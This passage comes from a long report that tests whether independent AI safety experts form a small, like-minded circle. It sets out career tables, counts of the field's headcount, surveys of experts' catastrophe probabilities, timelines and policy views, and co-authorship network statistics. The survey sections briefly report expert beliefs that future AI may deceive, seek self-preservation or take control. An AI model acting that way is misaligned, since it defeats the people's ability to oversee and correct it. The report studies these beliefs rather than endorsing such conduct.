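| Sayash Kapoor | Sceptic | Doctoral study, computer science, Princeton | Facebook | Graduate student, Princeton (2023) |
| Gary Marcus | Sceptic | PhD, cognitive science, MIT | Uber, which bought his start-up | Professor emeritus, New York University (2026) |
| Melanie Mitchell | Sceptic | PhD, computer science, Michigan | Portland State University | Professor, Santa Fe Institute (2025) |

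Three of the entries are old, and the people they describe may have changed jobs since. Whittlestone's comes from TIME's profile of her, and Narayanan's and Kapoor's come from Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023).

Twelve of the 19 have doctorates, none of them in law or political science. Six of the seven without a doctorate fear catastrophe, and those six work for nonprofits or for themselves. That may reflect the field's early growth outside universities. Seven of the 19 once worked for Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Facebook.

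Some patterns in the table result from the boundary rule. The rule reserves places for each camp, so the table can't show how large the camps are. The rule also favours people who write books and give interviews over the staff who draft briefings for officials, and English speakers over everyone else. All the universities and nonprofits in the last column are in the United States, Canada or Britain.

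TIME's lists of influential people in AI are weighted towards industry. *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) opens with 23 entries for "leaders", of whom 22 run or help run companies and the other is the acting head of the US government's centre for AI standards. The same category in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) consists entirely of executives, founders and investors. Independent experts also appear on these lists, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2023. TIME (2025) said its journalists had asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources to recommend people for that year's list. Ahmed's estimate that a fifth of the people on these lists come from AI safety therefore measures the prominence of AI safety people within the AI business, not the share of independent experts who belong to the community she studied.

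### What the institutions do

Lists of "AI safety labs" often mix independent institutions with companies and government bodies. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gathered papers from 35 labs and some individual authors. The labs include METR and the Center for AI Safety, but also Anthropic, Meta, Google Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. This mix is reasonable for a study of research papers, but using the list to count independent experts would overstate their number.

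The independent institutions do several kinds of work:

| Kind | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University centre | Trains researchers and publishes studies | Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley); Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (Cambridge) |
| Research nonprofit | Looks for technical ways to make models safer | Redwood Research; FAR.AI |
| Model evaluator | Tests models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often with the developer's cooperation | METR; Apollo Research |
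| Think tank | Turns research into proposals and briefs officials | Centre for the Governance of AI; Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Advocacy group | Lobbies, campaigns or protests | ControlAI; PauseAI |
| Training programme | Selects newcomers and pairs them with mentors | MATS; Astra Fellowship |
| Newsletter | Reports and judges other people's findings | Mowshowitz's newsletter; Transformer |

A university centre benefits from its host's standing but also depends on its host. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its researchers worked on existential risk long before the subject was respectable. In 2020 the university's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, according to the institute's closing statement. The faculty later decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024. Much of its work continued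 elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had already become a separate nonprofit, and by 2025 it had about 40 staff. Also in 2024, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave up most of its technical research and turned to advocacy.

Several new AI policy groups appeared in Washington in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) linked most of them to effective altruism (EA) through their donors or founders. Daniel Colson, who launched the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute that August, had helped run a project that aimed to start an EA student group at every college. Eric Gastfriend, a co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had co-founded such a group at Harvard. Both men had also built businesses, and by then Colson was trying to distance himself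 from the movement. Matsakis concluded that the groups belong to one ideological tradition even where they disagree on specifics. The founders' histories support this conclusion but are not evidence that the groups coordinated.

Advocacy groups address the public as well as officials, but have so far drawn small crowds. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. According to the article, turnout was low partly because people in the field had for years preferred closed meetings with executives and policymakers. They did so partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence.

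### How many people work in the field

In 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the field at the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers. About 300 did technical research and 100 did policy or other non-technical work. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, reached the same total in January 2023 in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* Its estimate had a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, so the agreement between the two figures is weak evidence that either is accurate.

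A September 2025 update to the 2022 count put the number of people working on AI safety at about 1,100, with 620 at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 non-technical ones. The update was based on a search for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visits to their websites, and estimates of how many people at each one worked on AI safety.

Both totals include people who are not independent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta account for 110 of them, and government bodies such as the European AI Office for another 136. Subtracting these leaves about 860 people. That figure is slightly too high because the nonprofit Apart Research appears twice in the list, once with 10 people and once with 40. It also includes start-ups such as Goodfire, which are independent of the frontier developers but have their own products to sell.

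Readers who knew the institutions said the list counted too few people at some and too many at others. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, compared with 10 on the list. An employee of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people worked on the governance of transformative AI. Similar disputes had arisen over the 2022 count, when one commenter insisted that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, had well under ten researchers focused on safety; it has 20 on the 2025 list.

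Two omissions matter more than these corrections. The list covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out most academics who study the same problems in ordinary university departments. It also includes only five Chinese groups, with about 45 people between them, and one reader named a Beijing institute that was missing.

The field is growing quickly, although nobody knows exactly how fast. In one model covering 2010 to 2025, the number of technical staff grows by 21% a year, which would double it in under four years. Non-technical staff appear to have increased fivefold between 2022 and 2025, but some of that increase may come from a longer list of organisations. For instance, the 2025 total includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, both of which had opened by 2018.

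Training programmes have probably already made the 2025 figures too low. Technical research fellowships will train an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field a year earlier. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. Shorter or less selective programmes probably place a smaller share, and one person may attend several, so adding all the fellows to the total would overstate it. 80,000 Hours has since raised its own estimate of the number working on the most important risks from advanced AI to "a few thousand people", as quoted in *What do I mean by AI Safety?*. By comparison, The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

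Counting AI ethics researchers would make the field much larger. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 4,226 papers on AI ethics and 2,182 on AI safety at the conferences it covered between 2020 and 2025. Paper counts are a poor measure of the number of researchers, and these probably understate safety research, since many safety researchers post their work on forums instead. Even so, a headcount limited to self-described safety organisations omits a research community that publishes about twice as many conference papers.

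OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025, more than three times the independent total that year. But few people at the AI developers work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimates that the companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. If she is right, independent safety experts may outnumber those inside the companies, though company staff can work with unreleased models that outsiders seldom see.

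### Age, sex, country and education

Survey results for the field vary with where researchers look for respondents. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 members of the effective altruism (EA) movement. It recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and promised $40 to charity for each eligible response. Most of the alignment researchers were under 30 and 84% were men, while most of the EA respondents were over 30 and 60% were men. Only about 40% of the alignment researchers had spent two years or more in the field, yet 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation.

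Some readers doubted that so many leaders could be so new, and suspected that the survey had attracted junior people, some of them running very small or informal groups. The sample also included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it does not describe only independent experts.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found an older and more academic group, at least by qualifications. It recruited mainly at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which Russell co-founded, and also included people who had written influential papers. Of its 93 respondents, 67.8% held or were completing a doctorate and 70.9% worked in academia. They had spent an average of 4.4 years in the field, and most came from rich Western democracies. The survey covered ethics as well as safety, with 32 respondents in technical research, 26 studying AI's effects on society, 25 in governance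 and 10 in moral philosophy and related subjects.

Neither survey drew a random sample, because nobody has a complete list of the field. Critics can cite the forum survey to portray AI safety as a youth movement, and defenders can cite the conference survey to portray it as an academic discipline, but neither survey establishes the average age or education of the people who advise governments. The shortage of women among alignment researchers is probably real, though the forums may exaggerate it. In the table of careers, whose entries were chosen by a different rule, only two of the 12 people who fear catastrophe are women.

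### Moving between companies and nonprofits

People move in both directions between frontier developers and independent institutions. Barnes worked at OpenAI before she started the testing project that became METR. The project began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher, now runs. Kokotajlo left OpenAI for forecasting, and Transformer describes Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, as an independent researcher. In the other direction, Karnofsky helped build Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University closed in 2024 after he moved to Anthropic.

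AI ethics researchers have made similar moves. Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when the company forced her out in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She then founded her own institute.

Some former employees have risked losing money to stay free to speak. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, although he could have lost valuable shares by refusing.

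Future jobs are a harder problem for the employment test, because nobody can look them up. A young researcher at a nonprofit who hopes to join Anthropic in two years may soften a report on its models. The same career services prepare people for jobs at nonprofits and AI companies. The 80,000 Hours job board advertises posts at both, and the organisations that respondents named to AE Studio ranged from Redwood Research to OpenAI. TIME reported that Whittlestone knew many people in AI safety and governance worked in industry, which brings conflicts of interest, and that she hoped to offer officials an alternative. But she had also worked on safety policy with prominent AI companies, and an adviser who never spoke to them would know little about how they operate.

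Some people hold two positions at once. By 2025 Hendrycks was directing the Center for AI Safety while advising Musk's xAI for a salary of one dollar. The salary gives him almost no financial stake, but he still has a working relationship with a frontier developer. "Independent" is therefore best read as describing someone's main job on a particular date. A legislator who wants to know whether an expert is impartial should also ask about shares, advisory roles and recent job applications.

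### The size of the field and the number consulted

The first part of the small-circle claim, that the group is small, is wrong if the group means everyone who works on AI risk outside companies and governments. The narrow count is more than 800 people, the looser estimate from 80,000 Hours is in the thousands, and both leave out most AI ethics researchers.

Officials, however, consult only part of the field. If 40 officials each asked five experts for advice, they might hear from 200 different people or from the same five, and the field's headcount would be the same either way. The critics could therefore be right about the experts who reach officials even though they are wrong about the field as a whole.

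The consulted group is probably much smaller. Officials presumably prefer to hear from senior people, but many researchers are new, and organisations struggle to find experienced ones. Most of the work is also about how models behave rather than how to draft laws. In *Whose Safety?*, 72% of the safety papers dealt with three technical subjects: the inner workings of models, attacks that expose their weaknesses, and training methods that align them with human wishes. Policy work is also tied to particular capitals. A specialist in American regulation usually has to live in or near Washington, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance.

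A group also does not need many staff to reach politicians. Colson's institute told Matsakis that it had met two dozen lawmakers within about two months of its launch. The 2025 count lists only one full-time employee at the institute, though that number may be too low.

Governments consult small numbers of people on most technical subjects, so a few dozen experts regularly advising officials on AI would not by themselves be evidence of a clique. Calling them one would require a comparison with other fields, such as the number of economists who advise on interest rates. Expertise can also be scarce. A ministry that wants to know how a new model behaves may have only a handful of evaluators to call, because few organisations outside the AI companies have been able to test it.

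## Surveys of what the experts believe

Surveys can test the second part of the small-circle claim, that the experts share beliefs. Beliefs about the probability of a catastrophe, timing and policy have to be considered separately, because someone can expect human-level AI within five years and think it harmless, or fear extinction and still oppose a pause. Hardly any surveys cover only independent experts. Most samples also include company engineers or officials, and the largest consist of AI researchers who may never have studied risk.

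### Who answered

The longest-running survey series comes from a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round since 2016, which appeared in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives details of the recruitment.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates which beliefs lie behind experts' disagreement. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London, 2026) compares researchers'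 views with those of the British public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares experts with the public and with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Survey | Whom the team asked | Answers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Authors at six leading AI conferences and journals, through 19,874 email invitations | 2,052 (10%), of which the team analysed 1,580 | December 2024 |
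| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk specialists in 37 countries, through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public sign-up form | 272; 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track | September to November 2025 |
| Field | 1,090 people, mostly authors at one large AI conference, plus doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a Cambridge safety programme | 111 (10%) | Published 2025 |
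| O'Donovan and colleagues | 99,516 authors of AI preprints | 4,260 usable; 7.6% of those invited began the survey | June and July 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public | Repeated surveys of the panel | April and May 2026 |

In the three surveys sent by mass email, at least nine in ten recipients did not reply. Researchers who are worried about AI may be more willing to answer questions about its dangers. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may instead over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. When Grace's team checked its 2023 round, most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about who answered but doesn't show whether those who didn't reply hold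 different views.

### The probability of a catastrophe

AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability of advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Portfolio, the median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The question also covers outcomes in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control, so it would be wrong to report the median as a 10% chance of extinction.

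Critics have suspected that the results depend on how the questions are worded. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the 2023 survey used four wordings across two questions about outcomes of this kind, and that the median was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the other. The researchers' answers were therefore fairly stable across wordings, but they are still opinions about an event that has never happened, so they can't be checked against past cases.

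The Delphi panel considered a shorter period and a much lower threshold. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at designing weapons, and 21% for cyberattacks and weapons. With "pragmatic" measures, only five risks stayed above 10%. The figure for AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones was 9%.

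These results do not mean that experts expect even one catastrophe. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the risks overlap, since one AI-designed weapon could count under several headings, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability. They raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Forecasting tournaments whose definition of catastrophe required 800 million deaths have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Different definitions of catastrophe, rather than disagreement about AI, may therefore explain most of the gap between "18 of 24" and a fraction of one per cent.

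O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for probabilities is a mistake, because it treats researchers as prophets and hides their uncertainty. They instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. Most researchers (87%) said that AI's benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. When given a list of harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

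The 3% and 10% figures are compatible because they come from different questions. The same researcher can give existential catastrophe a one-in-ten chance when asked for a number, but think first of fraud when asked what is worrying. Researchers sound preoccupied with extinction when activists quote only the 10%, and dismissive of it when critics quote only the 3%.

### Why experts disagree

Field asked respondents to rate nine statements and found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who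 saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution. Safety researchers rated the statement about turning off AIs 1.29 out of 5 on average, close to strong disagreement, while academics rated it 2.93.

This disagreement is about how future machines will work, and experiments could narrow it. It does not divide people neatly into the worried and the unworried. About 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% thought that such risks were overstated, so some respondents must have held both views. The two are compatible because a danger can deserve professional attention and still get too much publicity.

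The clusters also differed in their familiarity with AI safety ideas, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that more resources help with almost any goal, or knew only the name. The usual argument for existential risk depends on this idea. Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining their concepts.

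But reading the arguments may not cause the concern. Worried people may seek out the literature, and newcomers to the field may pick up its vocabulary and its fears together, as Ahmed's fieldwork suggests. The sample is too limited to show whether reading causes concern, because only about a tenth of it were safety researchers and most of those came from the fellowship where Field was working. The safety researchers also knew less than the others about some standard ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to say that the worried experts don't understand the engineering.

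### Timing

Forecasts of when AI will match people have moved closer, but they depend heavily on the question. AI Impacts' survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports that researchers' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. However, their date for when machines could take over every *occupation* was 2098. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and Grace's team does not fully understand the 56-year gap. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' forecast should therefore quote 2098 too.

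The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking when an AI model would reach a measurable result, an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of 2030 or earlier, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The experts were more cautious than forecasters with no special stake in AI, which does not fit the view that specialists exaggerate its progress. All three groups expected that at the end of 2026 the longest tasks a model could complete at that success rate would take a human expert between three and four hours. METR, whose measurements were to decide the question, added Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart while the survey was still open, so some panel members answered with older evidence than others.

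The institute began its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public to map "clashing narratives around AI", according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In an early survey, it asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. This distorted the answer, because a forecast of what colleagues will say differs from a forecast of what will happen, especially if the colleagues are likely to disagree. The institute restored the original wording after readers objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*.

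The spread within each group is as important as the median. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that in the institute's 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. In a small poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought that it would take a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across many intellectual tasks, which is a far easier standard to meet than "better than humans at everything", but respondents evidently still read the definition in different ways.

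### Halts, audits and other policies

Support for rules is broad, but it varies with what the rule would do. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and bias and discrimination. The experts were chosen for their recognised contributions, and four fifths worked at universities or nonprofits, so this sample comes closer than most to independent experts. Each row below gives the lowest and highest support for a measure across the four risks.

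| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before a model's release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

Disclosure and audits therefore have more consistent support than an automatic halt, though a majority supported even the halt for every risk. Licensing, under which a developer would need official permission to train or release a model, is not among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues prioritised. The figures probably make all the measures look more effective than they would be in practice, because the experts had to assume that the law required them and that competent regulators enforced them. An expert could also agree that a measure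 would work without wanting it, since it might cost too much. Three of the six authors, including the lead author, worked for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, and the team refined its list of measures at a workshop run by Russell's centre at Berkeley.

Experts are more divided over slowing AI development in general. When Field asked "when we should build AGI", most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon" rather than "never", while answers from people in industry varied more. In the Cybernews poll, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. The two reports may describe the same poll, since the second figure also counts those who want a stop. Even within AI safety,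 some of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* listed campaigning for a pause among the movement's mistakes.

Experts can agree that a risk is serious and still disagree about how to respond. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. They proposed different responses, and some argued that particular remedies would do more harm than the problem. The Delphi panel gave developers and governments the main responsibility for nearly every risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* goes on to suggest regulation, liability and compulsory insurance, but the team never asked the panel which measures would work, so these proposals are the team's own inference.

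Some researchers think that rules to prevent catastrophe are premature. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, a view that academics and industry staff held much more often than safety researchers did. But only 17% thought that safety work often slowed important progress and wasted time. O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers to stop speculating about future risks and deal with the harms that already concern the public. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, which found that experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. People who oppose rules about extinction may therefore still support other rules, as Marcus's case also shows.

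For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) invited 203 European specialists from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions to a two-round survey in 2024, and 29 took part. They agreed that lasting regulation would depend more on enforcement than on the technical detail or scope of the law. Several worried more about near-term harm to society than about existential risk, and more than half chose the concentration of power as a threat to democracy. They also thought that the policies they most wanted, such as citizens' panels, were among the less likely to happen, which suggests that they did not feel in control of policy.

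### How the choice of experts changes the answer

In February 2026, organisers surveyed guests before an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed was 10%, but their question set no deadline. The median guest gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

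Readers of the results objected that people who doubt the risk do not become safety leaders. Someone who thinks AI is harmless, or that human-level systems are a century away, will rarely choose a career preventing an AI catastrophe. AI ethics researchers are also unlikely to attend a meeting about extinction. One critic added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, and had then given them memos by prominent people who held those ideas. A defender of the survey replied that the guests' own votes soon decided which memos got attention, and that many guests had probably answered before reading them, but this reply did not address how the guests were chosen.

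The leaders' answers cannot be evidence that experts in general are alarmed, because a person almost had to be alarmed to be asked. The leaders could still be right, and they may have entered the field because they understood the evidence better than others did.

The effect does not require expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard event on existential risk, using a version of the AI Impacts question. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Slightly different wording and two years of AI progress explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. Interviews can mislead in the same way. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published conversations with 12 current and former staff of leading AI companies,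 one of whom put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and admits that the group is unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

An invented example shows how much the definition of "expert" can change a median. Suppose a small country has 15 people who study AI. Five work on preventing an AI catastrophe, and they put its probability at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%. Four study present harms and say 1%, 2%, 5% and 5%. The other six are computer scientists who don't work on risk, and they say 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 15%.

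| Who counts as an expert | Number of people | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers trying to prevent a catastrophe | 5 | 30% |
| Everyone who studies AI risk, including present harms | 9 | 10% |
| Everyone who studies AI | 15 | 5% |

A newspaper could report any of the three figures as the view of the country's experts, though nobody has changed their mind. The figure can also change when some people don't respond. If the four computer scientists who gave less than 5% ignored the email, 11 people would remain and the median would rise from 5% back to 10%.

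### Coordination or common evidence

Independent experts agree that AI could do great harm, that developers should disclose more, and that outsiders should test the developers' models. They disagree about probabilities, timing and whether to pause AI development. Even the guests at the invitation-only meeting gave chances of catastrophe ranging from 5% to 95%. The second part of the small-circle claim therefore holds for broad concerns but not for most of the questions a legislator would have to decide.

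The guests disagreed about whether to spend more on preventing a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with ours. This is the danger for which their movement is best known, so any agreed line should show most clearly here. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. They were closer to agreement on the danger of *people* using AI to seize power, on which 43 of the 59 wanted more effort. They also preferred extra spending on advocacy and policy to extra spending on technical research, so they shared a wish to influence governments but did not yet agree on what governments should do.

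Shared evidence explains some of the agreement better than coordination does. The largest change in the AI Impacts forecasts, about twelve years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which ChatGPT was released. The change occurred across a large international population of researchers whom no single funder or forum could have organised. Audits also have support among specialists in discrimination and in critical infrastructure, who have their own reasons to distrust companies that test themselves. People who react to the same evidence can still all be wrong, particularly if much of it is marketing. About 5% of the researchers in the London survey named hype as their greatest worry.

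Selection is another explanation, which critics of the alleged circle often mistake for coordination. A donor who funds only applicants worried about extinction will end up with worried grantees, even if they have never discussed what to say in public. The Delphi procedure could also have produced agreement, because participants saw one another's answers and could move towards them. But the answers were anonymous, which limits the influence of famous names, and participants still differed widely when asked for their three greatest concerns. The most popular choice, cyberattacks and weapons, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists.

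A single survey cannot separate these causes, because it records what people believe after they have joined the field. A better design would survey applicants to training programmes such as MATS before anyone is selected, then survey all of them again two years later, including those who were rejected. If the successful applicants were already more worried at the start, selection would explain the difference. If both groups started out equally worried and only the successful applicants became more so, the field would be changing their minds, through its arguments or through social pressure. If both groups changed together, the most likely cause would be something both could see, such as a new model or an accident.

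## Network maps of who works with whom

A network map records who knows or works with whom, while surveys record only what experts believe. Researchers can therefore use a map to test the first part of the small-circle claim, that the group is small and closely tied. Most maps of AI risk research use academic papers, because author lists are public and show who worked together.

### A network of six people

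A network consists of *nodes*, here people, and *ties*, here papers that two people wrote together. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cara study AI safety, while Dev, Ella and Finn study AI ethics. Each pair among Ana, Ben and Cara has written a paper together. Dev has written one paper with Ella, one with Finn and one with Cara. The network therefore has six ties.

*Density* is the share of possible ties that exist. Six people form 15 pairs, and six of those pairs have ties, so the density is 6/15, or 40%. *Homophily* is the tendency of people to form ties with others like themselves, measured as the share of ties that stay within a group. Only the tie between Cara and Dev crosses between fields, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%.

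*Brokerage* means lying on the shortest paths between other people. Ana can reach Ella in three steps, through Cara and then Dev. Nine pairs contain one person from each field, and Cara and Dev each lie between the two people in six of them. If either left the network, Ana and Ben would have no route to Ella or Finn. Cara and Dev hold these positions because of a single joint paper, so a broker isn't necessarily famous or powerful.

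### Labelling 6,442 papers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, applied these measures to the two fields. They presented the study at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and paid for it themselves. (Dani Roytburg, a machine learning researcher, is not the journalist of the same surname who reported Sacks's remarks.)

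The researchers began with 102,329 papers from 12 conference series, published between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition", and kept every paper that matched at least one. In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also many papers on other subjects. The researchers therefore used a language model to screen the remaining titles and abstracts and remove papers with a different main topic, which left 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90%.

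The keywords also determined the labels. A paper that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. The labels therefore describe a paper's vocabulary rather than its authors' loyalties. "Validation" is on the safety list, so a study of biased software that uses the word would count as mixed. A computer scientist who studies jailbreaks would count as a safety researcher even if she had no connection to effective altruism.

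Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, and the rest were split almost equally between safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also combined the scores of each author's papers and mapped the 4,564 people who had written at least two. Of these authors, however, 51% were mixed, 27% were pure safety and 22% were pure ethics. That so many had used both vocabularies is hard to reconcile with the "schism" that the study describes.

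### The 83.1% figure and its baseline

The main result was that 83.1% of ties between authors stayed within one field. This figure means little without a baseline, which is the share expected if people chose their partners at random. With two large groups of equal size whose members have equally many ties, half of all ties would stay within a group by chance (0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5). With a 90/10 split, 82% would (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), because most people would find a partner from the larger group.

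Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, corrects for this with a coefficient, r. It equals the observed share of within-group ties minus the expected share, divided by one minus the expected share. Random mixing gives 0, and a network in which no tie crosses between groups gives 1. The same 83.1% can therefore indicate strong separation or almost none:

| Split between the two groups | Within-group ties expected by chance | r if the observed share is 83.1% |
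|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 0.66 |
| 70/30 | 58% | 0.60 |
| 90/10 | 82% | 0.06 |

Roytburg and Miller used two baselines, each with 1,000 randomised networks. For one, they kept the ties and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. For the other, they kept each author's number of ties but changed who was tied to whom. Homophily in the real network exceeded both baselines by far more than chance would explain.

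Their other percentages suggest that the two fields are strongly separated. Among ties involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics was 68.2%. If the network contains only these two groups, exactly 83.1% of all ties are within a field, and safety authors make up about 55% of the ends of ties. Random mixing would put about 51% of ties within a field, so the assortativity coefficient, r, would be about 0.66. Newman calculates an r of 0.62 for sorting by race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992.

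The same arithmetic allows for only two groups, so the calculation apparently either excluded mixed authors or assigned each of them to the field they leaned towards. If it excluded them, the 83.1% omits half of the regular authors, including those most likely to work with both fields. The figure would then not support the study's conclusion that more than four in five of all collaborations stay within one field.

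### How few authors connect the fields

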